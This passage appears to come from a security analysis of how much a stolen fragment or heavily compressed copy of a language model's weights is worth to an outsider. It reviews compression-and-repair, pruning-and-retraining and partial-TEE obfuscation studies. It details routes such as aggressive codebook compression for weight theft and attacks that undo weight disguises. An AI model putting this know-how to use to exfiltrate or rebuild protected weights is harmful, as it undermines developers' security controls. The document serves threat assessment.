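With 70% removed, the recovery stage lowers perplexity from 214.9 to 13.3, close to the 10.9 of the learned projections. But the repaired copy's accuracy averages 36.0%, only 3.5 points above guessing. A few million tokens of text can evidently restore a damaged model's ability to predict encyclopedia prose without restoring much of its knowledge.

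The gap between the last two rows roughly measures how much access to W helps. It probably overstates the outsider's disadvantage, since an outsider could train every number in the thin matrices instead of small adapters, and could use thousands of times more text.

Some corrections that sound like repair still need the original weights. In an early version of *SVD-LLM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) recalculated one thin matrix in each layer after truncation. They chose B′ to minimise ‖WX′ − B′AX′‖², where W is the original weight matrix and X′ holds the inputs from the layers already compressed. An exact formula gives B′ without training, but it requires W. Even with this correction, LLaMA-7B compressed by 60% averaged 31% on seven tests, about the same as guessing.

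An outsider also can't use the intact model as a teacher, but this seems to matter much less. Lavrinovics, Letizia and colleagues (2026), in *SigmaScale*, truncated Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B after learning a scaling factor for every row and column. They then compared fine-tuning each copy on the answers in Alpaca with fine-tuning it to match the intact model's next-token probabilities. With half the parameters of the compressed matrices removed, the Llama copy kept 21% of its above-chance accuracy on five tests without the teacher and 23% with it. The Qwen copy kept 43% either way. Bini and colleagues also found a small difference. With 70% removed, their projections averaged 40.4% accuracy when trained without a teacher and 42.2% when trained with one.

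In the same comparison, the outcome depended heavily on the model. After SVD-LLM's truncation and fine-tuning, again with half removed, Lavrinovics and colleagues' copy of Qwen3-8B kept 54% of the original's above-chance accuracy, but their copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept only 25%. Chekalina and colleagues' copy of Llama-3.1-8B kept 8% on a similar set of tests without any retraining, so fine-tuning helped but still left the Llama copy badly damaged.

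These experiments only tested ranks far above those of adapters, since removing 70% of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix still leaves rank 614. The share of accuracy that the recovery stage saves falls from 78% to 14% as the cut grows from 30% to 70%, so with the same small amount of text it would very likely save nothing measurable at rank 16. A billion tokens might do better, but none of these experiments trained a low-rank copy on anywhere near that many.

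### Why coarse copies hold more per byte

Coarse copies need much less repair, and practically none at four bits per weight. *Robust Ultra Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization via Stable Diagonal Curvature Estimate* (2026) includes a test of the simplest method, which rounds each weight of Llama-3.1-8B to the nearest available value.

The rounding took about two seconds, and the copy kept 96% of the above-chance accuracy on eight tests. At three bits, rounding kept 75%, and a more careful method called AWQ kept 86%. GPTQ, also at three bits, had a better perplexity than AWQ (8.33 against 8.90) but its accuracy was close to guessing, so perplexity can be a misleading guide to accuracy.

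Information theory helps explain why coarse copies do so well. If the weights were independent, normally distributed random numbers, the best possible code with b bits per parameter would leave a squared error of 2^(−2b) times the squared norm. With one bit per parameter, the copy could therefore keep 75% of the squared norm. A rank-128 copy of a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes up the same space at 16 bits per number and keeps 11%. With an eighth of a bit per parameter, the size of a rank-16 copy, the best code could keep 16%, while the low-rank copy keeps 1.5%. The gap is wide, although practical codes don't reach this limit and low-rank copies keep somewhat more of trained matrices than of random ones.

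It is also possible to make a low-rank copy out of very coarse numbers. Mei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ShamAN-Q*, build on an earlier method, NanoQuant, that stores two thin matrices whose entries are all +1 or −1, plus a 16-bit scale for each row and column of W. An m by n matrix then takes

(r + 16)(m + n)/mn bits per parameter.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a budget of one bit per parameter allows rank 2,032 when the thin matrices hold one-bit numbers, compared with rank 128 when they hold 16-bit numbers. At about one bit per parameter, Mei and colleagues' copy of Qwen3-4B has a perplexity of 13.80 on WikiText-2. Bini and colleagues' copy of the same model, with 70% removed, has 16.2, although it stores 16 bits per number and uses nearly five times as much space for the same layers. Bini and colleagues report 8.0 for the intact model.

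Preparing the one-bit copy requires the full model throughout. Mei and colleagues fit the signs layer by layer to reproduce the original's behaviour, then tune the scales until the copy's next-token probabilities match the original's. Like the result for learned projections, this one therefore shows what a prepared file can hold, but it provides little evidence of what an outsider could do with a badly made one.

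### Repairing a coarse copy with public text

The most direct evidence on repair by an outsider comes from Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They compress the weights without regard to whether the copy can run, and leave repair to whoever receives it.

1. Split the weights of each layer into small groups. Use k-means clustering to find a limited set of typical patterns, called a codebook, and replace each group by the number of the pattern closest to it. With groups of eight weights and 256 patterns, for example, each group takes eight bits, or one bit per weight, plus the space for the codebook.
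2. Subtract the result from the original weights and compress what is left over in the same way, for one to four rounds in total. Then fit a scale for each group.
3. The recipient rebuilds full-size matrices from the codes and trains them on public text, followed by instructions and answers. The weights can take any values during this training, because the repaired model no longer has to fit into a small file.

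The third step needs neither the original weights nor a teacher. Brown and colleagues used 50 million tokens for Qwen2-7B and 1 billion for Qwen2-1.5B, about 0.014% of the 7 trillion tokens in the latter's original training. They gave randomly initialised models the same training.

| Starting point | Bits per parameter | MMLU accuracy | Above-chance accuracy kept | Loss on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
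| Qwen2-1.5B, intact | 16 | 56.5% | 100% | 3.28 |
| Copy, 1 billion tokens | 2.03 | 55.5% | 97% | 3.33 |
| Copy, 1 billion tokens | 1.15 | 54.9% | 95% | 3.69 |
| Copy, 1 billion tokens | 0.58 | 48.4% | 74% | 4.27 |
| Random weights, 1 billion tokens | – | 25.6% | 2% | 6.07 |
| Qwen2-7B, intact | 16 | 70.5% | 100% | 2.55 |
| Copy, 50 million tokens | 3.01 | 65.5% | 89% | 2.81 |
| Copy, 50 million tokens | 2.26 | 61.2% | 80% | 3.16 |
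| Copy, 50 million tokens | 1.5 | 48.5% | 52% | 3.22 |
| Random weights, 50 million tokens | – | 27.4% | 5% | 6.0 |

(The row labels in the original table run opposite to the strength of compression, so "low compression" there refers to the smallest files.)

The copy of Qwen2-1.5B at 1.15 bits per weight is about 14 times smaller than the original and loses 1.6 points on MMLU. Almost all of its score must come from the copied weights, since the same training leaves a random model at chance. The retraining was also essential, because a copy of the same size made with AQLM, a quantization method designed for models that have to run in compressed form, scored 23.5%.

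The randomly initialized models are a weak baseline for loss on C4. Their loss is about 6 after both 50 million and a billion tokens, which suggests that the training settings suited repair much better than training from scratch. A well-tuned random model would probably have a far lower loss, though it would almost certainly still score at chance on MMLU after so little training.

Retraining helped Qwen2-7B less. At 2.26 and 3.01 bits, AQLM scored 60.3% and 65.6%, about the same as the retrained copies. Retraining clearly helped only at 1.5 bits, where the retrained copy scored 48.5% and AQLM scored 34.0%. The smaller model recovered better at even fewer bits, probably because its retraining budget was twenty times larger, but Brown and colleagues changed the model and the budget together, so we can't separate the two effects.

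MMLU may also overstate how much capability the repaired copies keep. In Gromov and colleagues' layer-removal experiments, GSM8K scores began to fall long before MMLU scores did. A copy that keeps 95% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU could therefore have lost much more than 5% of its ability to work through a calculation.

### Claims of hundredfold compression

Brown and colleagues also claim that weights can be compressed up to 100 times with minimal trade-offs, and suggest that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160 times, to 0.1 bits per parameter. The smallest copy they tested on MMLU, at 0.58 bits per parameter, is only 28 times smaller than the original and had already lost a quarter of its above-chance accuracy. They base the larger claims on the mean squared error between the original and compressed weights, and did not run full evaluations on the Llama 3 models.

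Weight error is poor evidence for this purpose. A copy can keep most of a matrix's squared norm and still perform at chance, as the truncated small transformers did. At 0.1 bits per parameter, even the best possible code for independent, normally distributed weights would leave 87% of the squared norm as error. Real weights have some structure that a code can exploit, but their singular values look so close to those of a random matrix that a nearly faithful copy at that size is implausible.

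The error may be low simply because the weights are small. If a matrix's entries average zero and have standard deviation s, replacing them all with zeros gives a mean squared error of s². Wider models tend to have smaller weights, so their error can look low even when the copy retains almost nothing of the original. This could also partly explain why larger models appear to compress better.

Brown and colleagues retrained compressed versions of some small Pythia models and measured their loss. For the smallest, with 70 million parameters, loss began to climb steeply below about 0.5 to 0.6 bits per parameter, well above 0.1. The trend was less clear in the larger Pythia models.

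They also assume that part of a model is far less valuable than the whole, but their experiments don't test this because every copy covers the full set of layers. Nobody in these studies retrained a copy that was both coarsely compressed and missing layers, which is what an outsider would have if a transfer of compressed weights stopped halfway.

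## Starting from a fragment compared with training from scratch

The retrained coarse copies easily beat models that started from random weights, but those baselines had learned very little. *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer comparison, with up to 500 billion training tokens and a separate search for a good learning rate in each experiment. Its results let us estimate how many training tokens a fragment replaces.

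### Half of an 8-billion-parameter model

The main experiment has four steps:

1. Train a parent model of Llama-3.1-8B's shape (32 layers, 8.0 billion parameters) from random weights on 200 billion tokens of web text.
2. Remove parts of it until about 4.5 billion parameters remain, so that the share removed is about 44%.
3. Retrain the remaining part on 50 billion new tokens, using ordinary next-token prediction.
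4. Train two models of the same reduced shape from random weights, one on the 50 billion tokens from step 3 and the other on all 250 billion.

Xu and colleagues tried several ways of removing parts of a model. One deletes the 16 consecutive layers whose removal raises the loss least. Others keep every layer but shrink its matrices by deleting channels, which are single coordinates of the vectors that pass between layers or of the wider vectors inside the feed-forward parts. The most fine-grained methods set half of the individual weights to zero. Wanda, for example, zeroes the weights whose size multiplied by their typical input size is smallest.

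The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of common sense, school science and reading. Guessing would score about 34%, and the intact parent model scores 68.6%.

| Parts removed (method) | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Retrained copy, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron-depth) | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Channels (Minitron-width) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
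| Attention heads and feed-forward channels (FLAP) | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Channels chosen by training (Sheared LLaMA) | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Two of every four weights (Wanda) | 61.5% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| Two of every four weights (SparseGPT) | 62.1% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| Half the weights, anywhere (Wanda) | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| Half the weights, anywhere (SparseGPT) | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |

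With the same 50 billion tokens, every copy beats its scratch baseline by 3.7 to 8.8 points. The results against the 250-billion-token baseline are mixed. Xu and colleagues conclude that longer training from scratch can make up for the removal of large parts but not for the removal of individual weights. The table only partly supports this, because FLAP removes fairly large parts and has the biggest lead over the longer-trained baseline. Many of the differences are also small. The error estimates for the eight tests imply a standard error of about 0.4 points for each average, and each setting had only one run.

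The copies with individual weights removed may be ahead partly because their baseline is weak. Xu and colleagues note that a network with fixed gaps at scattered positions is hard to train from random weights. Someone training from scratch wouldn't choose such a network, and the best ordinary model of about the same size scored 67.5% after 250 billion tokens, close to the best copy's 68.1%. Scattered weights are also inefficient to steal because the file has to record which positions it contains. It takes about 9 bits per parameter, more than twice the size of a four-bit copy that hardly needs repair.

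A copy's performance before retraining is a poor predictor of its performance afterwards. Before retraining, the Minitron-width copy had a perplexity of 36,762 on WikiText-2 and scored 33.5%, no better than guessing. The copy with whole layers removed did much better, with a perplexity of 364 and a score of 41.5%, but after both were retrained on 50 billion tokens the Minitron-width copy was ahead. A low-rank copy that produces nonsense could therefore still be a useful starting point, though the Minitron-width copy kept more than half of the parent's parameters and an adapter-sized copy would keep about 1%.

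### The saving in tokens

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with budgets from 10 to 500 billion tokens. They also made copies of Meta's released Llama-3.1-8B, which trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75 times as many as their own parent. These are the accuracies for copies that keep 16 of the 32 layers:

| Training tokens | From scratch | Copy of the 200-billion-token parent | Copy of Meta's model |
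|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 49.8% | 60.7% | 61.9% |
| 30 billion | 55.5% | 62.6% | 64.1% |
| 50 billion | 60.7% | 64.4% | 64.8% |
| 250 billion | 66.0% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| 500 billion | 67.3% | 68.1% | 69.2% |

(The paper gives 63.4% for the copy of Meta's model at 50 billion tokens, but the eight scores behind it average 64.8%.)

As training continues, the copy's lead in accuracy over a model trained from scratch falls from 10.9 points to 0.8, which Xu and colleagues describe as a diminishing advantage. But the number of tokens the copy saves grows. After 10 billion tokens, the copy of the smaller parent scores 60.7%. The scratch model needs 50 billion to reach that score, so the copy saves 40 billion. After 50 billion, the copy scores 64.4%. Interpolating between the scratch results on a logarithmic scale suggests that a scratch model would need about 150 billion tokens to match that,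 a saving of about 100 billion, and the loss figures lead to almost the same estimate. After 250 billion, the copy roughly matches a scratch model trained on 430 to 500 billion tokens, a saving of around 200 billion.

Both trends occur because accuracy rises more and more slowly as training continues, so a one-point lead late in training represents far more tokens than one early on. This also makes the last estimate imprecise, because a half-point error would change it by about 100 billion tokens. The benefit shrinks as a multiple at higher targets. The scratch model needs five times as many tokens as the copy at the lowest target, three times at the middle one and a little under twice at the highest.

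Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so saving 100 billion tokens on a 4.5-billion-parameter model saves about 28% of the compute used to train the 8-billion-parameter parent on 200 billion tokens. The fragment contains 56% of the parent's parameters, so its value at this target is about half of what its size would suggest.

### Whole layers or a slice of every layer

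Copies made by removing layers lose their advantage over models trained from scratch as more layers are removed. Xu and colleagues removed larger shares of the model, cutting either whole layers or channels, and again compared each copy with a from-scratch model of the same shape after 50 billion tokens of training.

| Share removed | Layers left when cutting whole layers | Advantage in points, whole layers cut | Advantage in points, channels cut |
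|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 16 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| 61–65% | 8 | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| 75–76% | 4 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| 81% | 2 | −0.2 | 5.1 |

(The paper labels the four levels 50%, 62.5%, 75% and 81.3%. The shares here come from its parameter counts.)

With 2 of 32 layers left, the copy has the same loss as a model trained from scratch, to two decimal places. It still has the parent's embedding table and output matrix, which make up about 70% of its 1.5 billion parameters, so these evidently save little of the training that such a shallow model needs. An outsider who obtained them without most of the layers could also gain little over training from scratch, at least when training on 50 billion tokens.

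Copies with channels removed keep a lead of about 5 points even at the same 81%. *Small LLMs* says in its abstract that the advantage nearly vanishes at the highest ratio, but this applies only to copies with whole layers removed. Removing channels probably preserves more of the advantage because a narrow copy still performs all 32 steps of the original computation in some form, while a two-layer copy has lost 30 of them. A low-rank copy also keeps part of every layer, so it may retain more of the advantage than its size suggests, but nobody has tested this at adapter ranks.

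The channel results may understate the advantage of starting from a fragment. In the detailed results, the WikiText-2 perplexity of the copy with 44% removed worsens from 8.03 after 30 billion tokens to 9.01 after 50 billion. The smaller copy, with 61% removed, does better after 50 billion tokens, at 8.62. Neither more training nor a larger copy should make the result worse, so the 50-billion-token run behind the 66.3% in the main table probably went badly. After 30 billion tokens, the reported average was 69.4%, above the 250-billion-token baseline. If that figure is right, training from scratch does not catch up with this kind of copy as early as Xu and colleagues conclude.

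A better-trained parent matters more for copies that keep part of every layer than for copies that drop whole layers. When Xu and colleagues removed channels from Meta's model and retrained it on 50 billion tokens, its loss on held-out web text was 2.39. A model of the same shape trained from scratch still had a loss of 2.44 after 500 billion tokens, so starting from the copy saved more than 450 billion. The copy with half the layers of Meta's model reached a loss of 2.50, which a scratch model would reach after about 225 billion tokens. Comparing accuracy instead gives about 175 billion. Subtracting the 50 billion tokens of retraining leaves a saving of 125 to 175 billion, compared with about 100 billion for the weaker parent.

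Even training a 4.5-billion-parameter model on 450 billion tokens would take only about 1.7% of the computing used to train Meta's parent model. This is a lower limit, since no model trained from scratch in the experiment matched the copy, but it shows that a fragment's measured value can be far less than the computing used to train the original. None of the retrained copies regained the original's accuracy of 74.0%, even after 500 billion tokens.

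The results for FLAP and Sheared LLaMA at other budgets are less trustworthy. OpenBookQA has 500 test questions, so every score should be a multiple of 0.2%, but the tables include scores such as 36.5% and 33.5%. The figures for whole layers don't have this problem.

The researchers had access to the full parent model when they chose which parts to keep, as in most of the layer-removal experiments. These results don't show how far behind a copy with 16 arbitrary layers would still be after training on 50 billion tokens.

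### Who paid for the parent

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) made a much stronger claim about savings in an older paper, *Sheared LLaMA*. They cut LLaMA-2-7B down to 2.7 billion parameters (60% removed) and 1.3 billion (81% removed). They first used 0.4 billion tokens to train a set of switches, one for each layer, head and channel, to find a good subset of a chosen shape. They then trained the remaining weights on another 50 billion tokens.

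The larger copy averaged 56.7% on 11 tests, slightly above the 55.7% of OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, an open model trained from scratch on 1 trillion tokens. The copy had matched OpenLLaMA after using about 1/32 of OpenLLaMA's training budget, which is the basis for the paper's claim of 3% of the compute.

That 3% excludes Meta's training of the parent, LLaMA-2-7B, on 2 trillion tokens. By the same estimate, training the parent took about five times as much compute as training OpenLLaMA. So a developer who has to train the parent first saves no compute with this method unless the parent is useful for something else.

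Excluding the parent's training cost is correct for someone who obtained a fragment without paying for the parent. That person is choosing whether to spend a given budget on the fragment or on a new model, so the relevant comparison in Xu and colleagues' experiment is with the 50-billion-token baseline. The 250-billion-token baseline is relevant to a developer deciding whether to train a parent at all, although it also helps an outsider by showing how quickly a new model improves.

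A small organisation could afford the computation. At the training speeds that Xia and colleagues report, retraining the 2.7-billion-parameter copy would take 16 GPUs about seven and a half days. Searching for the best subset would take eight GPUs about another seven hours, but the search needs the full parent model, so a smuggler would have to run it inside the enclave.

The comparison with OpenLLaMA is less controlled than Xu and colleagues' work, because the models were trained on different data. Xia and colleagues defend their result by pointing to TinyLlama-1.1B, which was trained on 3 trillion tokens, more than were used for LLaMA-2-7B and the copy combined. TinyLlama averaged 50.0%, while their 1.3-billion-parameter copy averaged 51.0%. But TinyLlama is smaller than the copy, and training it took about a quarter of the computation used to train LLaMA-2-7B.

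In an early test with the Pythia models, whose training data are public, Xia and colleagues cut a 410-million-parameter model down to 160 million. After 10 billion tokens of training, the copy averaged 43.5%, about the same as a 160-million-parameter Pythia trained from scratch on 300 billion. This thirtyfold difference in training tokens is far larger than any in Xu and colleagues' experiment with whole layers. One likely reason is that such a small model stops improving long before 300 billion tokens, so the model trained from scratch gained little from much of its training.

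The retrained copies also lacked the harder skills. The 2.7-billion-parameter copy scored 26.4% on MMLU, barely above chance, and 2.4% on GSM8K, while the intact parent scored 46.6% and 13.7%. Models of similar size trained from scratch did no better on either test, so we can't say how many training tokens starting from a fragment saves for these skills. Xu and colleagues did not use either test.

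An outsider can also start from a public model instead of random weights. Xia and colleagues tested this by taking INCITE-Base-3B, a public model similar in size to their partial copy of LLaMA-2-7B, and continuing its training on the same kind of data as the copy. INCITE started with higher accuracy but soon levelled off, and the copy overtook it. So a fragment of a stronger model can be a better starting point than a complete weaker model. Xia and colleagues caution that they may have chosen a poor learning schedule for INCITE. They also expect a fragment to lose its advantage when the public model is nearly as good as the model the fragment came from.

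Starting from a fragment saves more training tokens for some kinds of text than for others. During retraining, the 1.3-billion-parameter copy caught up on computer code faster than on general web pages, relative to the loss that Xia and colleagues predicted for a new model of that size. To correct this, they measured the remaining gap for each kind of text every few hundred steps and drew more from the kinds that lagged. Web pages from C4 rose from 15% to 49% of the training text, and accuracy improved.

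### Retraining with the original as teacher

Nvidia's Minitron method has the largest reported reductions in training data at a practical model size, but it relies on the intact model throughout. It starts a smaller model from the weights that remain after pruning, then trains it with the original as teacher, a technique called distillation. *Small LLMs* used only Minitron's rules for choosing what to remove. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), an 8-billion-parameter model made with the full method from the 15-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 needed 40 times fewer training tokens than Nemotron-3 8B, an earlier model of the same size. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies the method to a Polish model, says it needs less than 3% of the original training data and cites MMLU gains of up to 16% over models of equal size trained from scratch.

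An outsider with a fragment couldn't reproduce this directly. The method needs the original model's full set of probabilities for each token, tens of thousands of numbers that commercial services don't normally provide. Xu and colleagues retrained without a teacher, so their results are closer to the outsider's situation. The teacher made little difference in the smaller repair experiments on truncated models, but those used only a few million tokens. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* recommends training on the teacher's outputs alone. It is unclear how much the lack of a teacher would hurt an outsider training on tens of billions of tokens.

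*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) compares two Minitron versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each reduced to about 4 billion parameters. The version made by removing channels had better overall accuracy than the one made by removing layers, which agrees with Xu and colleagues' results on this point.

### A formula for recovery after removal

If recovery followed a simple formula, we could predict a fragment's value without running each experiment. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *P² Law*, fitted one to six open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They removed 15% to 35% of each model and retrained the rest on up to 1 billion tokens. Their formula is

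L = L₀ + (1/ρ)^γ × (1/N₀)^δ × (N_C/N₀^α + D_C/D^β + E),

where L is the loss after retraining, L₀ the intact model's loss, ρ the share removed, N₀ the intact model's parameter count and D the number of retraining tokens. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results.

For the Llama models with layers removed, γ is −1.08, so the excess loss, L − L₀, grows almost in proportion to the share removed. The constant β is 0.23, so halving the part of the excess loss that responds to training takes about 20 times as many tokens. An outsider therefore gets most of the available recovery early, which fits the success of the short healing runs after layer removal.

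The formula is not suited to estimating the value of a leak. When Chen, Hu and colleagues fitted it to smaller models and used it to predict a larger model's loss, the predicted level was usually wrong, though the formula still predicted how fast the loss would fall. It also doesn't cover models trained from scratch, so it can't be used to calculate how many training tokens a fragment would save. A leaked fragment would also often be missing far more than 35% of the parameters.

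The formula did not fit Llama-3.1-8B with channels removed, and removing layers from that model gave better results than removing channels. Xu and colleagues found the reverse with the same architecture at 10 billion tokens and above. The different training budgets may explain this, since Xu and colleagues' channel-cut copies started out much worse and may need more than a billion tokens to overtake the layer-cut ones. If so, an outsider would do better with complete layers on a small training budget and with a slice of every layer on a large one.

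### Growing a fragment back to full size

All of these experiments train a model smaller than the original. An outsider who wanted the original's abilities would have reason to build a full-size model instead, because a half-size model has less capacity however long it trains.

Adding new layers to a fragment is easy, since each layer only adds its result to the vector it receives. If the final matrices of a new layer's attention and feed-forward parts are both zero, the layer adds nothing, and the enlarged model behaves exactly like the fragment. Training can then change those matrices gradually, as it does with a LoRA adapter that starts from zero. The outsider could also fill each gap with a copy of a neighbouring layer, which would change the model's behaviour immediately but give the new layer trained weights to start from.

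There is little evidence on whether either approach would recover what the missing layers did. Progressive stacking, a 2019 method, trains a shallow BERT and then copies its layers to start a deeper one. Xia and colleagues list it among methods for reducing training costs, but caution that such methods may not consistently deliver the claimed savings. Progressive stacking starts from a complete shallow model, so it doesn't show whether new layers can replace specific missing ones.

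In the experiments so far, the only full-size copies that researchers rebuilt and retrained were Brown and colleagues' coarse ones, which had all their layers. Someone with a low-rank copy could multiply the thin matrices together and train every entry of the resulting full-size matrices, but researchers didn't try this in any of these studies.

A rebuilt half-size model should also be compared with a new full-size model, which learns more from each token. Xu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter parent scored 68.6% after 200 billion tokens of training from scratch. The copy with half of its layers scored 68.1% after 500 billion tokens of retraining, which took about 40% more compute than training the parent. The copy did better on WikiText-2, with a perplexity of 7.96 against the parent's 9.0, so the comparison isn't decisive. But it suggests that with a budget of this size, an outsider who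 has half the layers of a weakly trained model gains little by retraining them at half size rather than training a full-size model from scratch.

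## Security experiments in which the attacker holds part of the weights

In the retraining experiments, the outsider had a fragment of the weights and ordinary text to train on. Someone who holds part of a commercial model can usually also send questions to the complete model and train on its answers. Security researchers have measured how much a fragment helps an attacker who can already do this, but in many of their experiments the attacker also had the public model from which the owner had made the secret one.

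### Models split between protected and exposed hardware

A company that installs a model on its customers' devices can run it inside protected hardware, such as an enclave, so that the customers can't read the weights. This can make the model up to 50 times slower, so some designs protect only part of the weights and run the rest on an ordinary graphics processor. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested five of these designs on small image classifiers.

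The owner of each classifier had trained a public model further on private data. The attacker had the same public model, the exposed weights, and the classifier's answers for a set of images less than 1% the size of the classifier's training set. The attacker put the exposed weights into the public model and trained the resulting copy on those answers. The table shows the copy's average accuracy over 12 combinations of network and dataset.

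| What the protected hardware hid | Accuracy of the attacker's copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% |
| The first four layers | 79% |
| The last layer | 78% |
| No weights, but the exposed weights were disguised | 78% |
| The 1% of weights with the largest size | 76% |
| A random fifth of the layers | 73% |
| Everything | 24% |

In the last row, the attacker had only the public model and the answers. The exposed weights gave the attacker 82% to 91% of the difference between holding none of the private model and holding all of it. The 24% baseline is probably low because the attacker had so few answers to train on. With more answers, the exposed weights would have added less.

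Hiding more layers gave more protection, but the share that had to be hidden varied. In AlexNet, Zhang and colleagues hid layers, working backwards from the output, until the attacker did no better than with no weights. They had to hide the whole network on two datasets, but only the layers that do 39% of the computation on the other two.

These results show less about attacks on a secret base model, because the attacker had the public model from which the owner's training started. That gave the attacker an approximate copy of every withheld layer. Someone with half the layers of a closed developer's own model would have nothing comparable to fill the gaps. Layers from an unrelated public model probably wouldn't fit, because separately trained models use different directions to represent the same things.

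### Disguised language model weights

Language models are even harder to run on protected hardware. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes running a whole leading model there as impractical because of limits on memory and speed. Recent Nvidia server processors can protect a whole model, but much of the hardware in use can't. Several designs therefore disguise the large weight matrices and let an ordinary graphics processor do the multiplications. The protected hardware keeps the key to the disguise and uses it to correct the results.

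ArrowCloak, a 2025 design, disguises a weight matrix by rescaling each column, adding a multiple of the same secret vector to each, and shuffling the columns. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) undid this disguise using only the disguised matrices and the public model from which the private model was fine-tuned, without querying the private model or using training data. They matched at least 99.92% of the shuffled columns to the right columns of the public model. Their rebuilt versions of BERT-base, GPT-2 and an image model, all fine-tuned as classifiers, gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs.

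A stronger version of the disguise adds a mixture of r secret vectors to each column. Liu and colleagues tried it on a BERT-base model that labels text as positive or negative. When they raised r from 64 to 512, the rebuilt model's agreement with the original fell from 95.5% to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. They still matched 99.98% of the columns, so knowing where each column belongs is not enough to rebuild a working model.

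This test is roughly the reverse of a low-rank leak. The secret vectors are random mixtures of the matrix's own columns, so they lean towards its leading singular directions, and the attacker keeps only what lies outside the secret vectors. Most of BERT-base's matrices have columns of 768 numbers, so the disguise covers a twelfth of the directions when r is 64 and two thirds when r is 512. The copy still worked after the smaller loss, but the attacker also had the public model, which makes the remaining directions look more valuable than they would be on their own.

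Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, attacked a broader family of disguises that includes ArrowCloak. Their attacker had the public model, several differently disguised copies of the same weights, and labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the original training set. They report that the attack produced accurate copies of models protected by earlier designs. Their own new disguise reduced the copies' accuracy, on average, to what an attacker achieves without the weights, but they tested it only against an attack they had not adapted to it.

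The largest model in that study has 1.5 billion parameters. Both studies assume that the attacker knows the public model, so the results matter most to companies that sell fine-tuned versions of open models. They provide little evidence about disguised weights from a secret base model, because the attacker would have no public columns to compare them with.

### Replacing hidden layers by training on the model's answers

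*A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested a case closer to a leak from a secret base model. The attacker had most of a language model's layers but no approximate copy of the missing ones. The attacker replaced the missing layers with random weights of the right shape, then trained the whole model on the original's answers to 51,000 prompts. Half of the prompts came from MMLU and half from Alpaca, the set of instructions used in several of the repair experiments.

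Each percentage below is the copy's raw score divided by the original's. "First layers" means the first two layers in Llama-2-70B and Phi-2, and the first layer in the other models.

| Model | Last layer hidden: MMLU | Last layer hidden: GSM8K | Last layer hidden: average of all tests | First layers hidden: average | All layers hidden: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 97% | 80% | 78% | 22% | 23% |
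| Llama-2-7B | 110% | 79% | 87% | 25% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 31% | 74% | 23% | 23% |
| Phi-2 | 100% | 86% | 89% | 24% | 22% |

Replacing a missing last layer takes fairly little training. The MMLU figures probably overstate the recovery, because half of the training prompts came from that test. GSM8K is a better guide, and three of the four copies kept at least about four fifths of the original's score on it. With 500,000 prompts instead of 51,000, the average for Llama-2-7B rose from 87% to 97%. These results fit the layer-removal experiments, in which Lu and colleagues used a few hours of training to repair a model that had lost its last eight layers.

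With the first layers hidden, the attacker recovered practically nothing. The averages of 22% to 25% come mostly from guessing on multiple-choice tests. For example, the copy of Llama-2-7B scored 53% of the original's result on MMLU. Chekalina and colleagues measured 46% for the intact chat model, so the copy got about 24% of the questions right, and guessing would get 25%. All four copies scored about zero on GSM8K and programming tests. By this measure, having 31 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers helped the attacker no more than having none. Using ten times as many prompts raised the average only from 25.3% to 25.8%.

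This result seems to depend heavily on how the attacker replaced the hidden layer. Huang and colleagues also hid single layers at other positions in Llama-2-7B, and the copy's average stayed near 20% whenever the hidden layer came before about the fourteenth. But *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* found that layers 10 to 14 of LLaMA-2-7B are among the easiest to do without. An attacker missing layer 11 would therefore have had a much better copy by leaving it out than by replacing it with random weights and training the result.

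This is probably because a missing layer adds nothing to the vector passing through, while a random layer adds noise that all the later layers must process and that a short training run may not remove. So hiding a single layer near the middle offers little protection, despite what these averages suggest. Hiding the first layer may protect more, since Gromov and colleagues also found that losing early layers does more harm. But Huang and colleagues report no copy that left the first layer out or started it from weights that add nothing.

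Huang and colleagues also support hiding early layers with a theorem about an infinitely deep network made only of simplified attention layers. If the hidden layer lies before a certain depth, an imperfect replacement almost surely makes the vectors for all the tokens in a text collapse onto a single direction. Real models have finite depth and feed-forward parts, so the theorem doesn't explain the measured results by itself. The best layers to hide also varied between models in practice. In Phi-2, only the very first layers gave strong protection, while in the small model OPT-350M, hiding middle layers worked best.

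The training budget was also small. At a few hundred tokens per example, 500,000 examples would be 100 to 200 million tokens, while Xu and colleagues used 50 billion to compare fragments with models trained from scratch. An outsider with a large budget could probably rebuild a first layer, which is about 3% of a 7-billion-parameter model, but nobody has measured how many tokens this would take.

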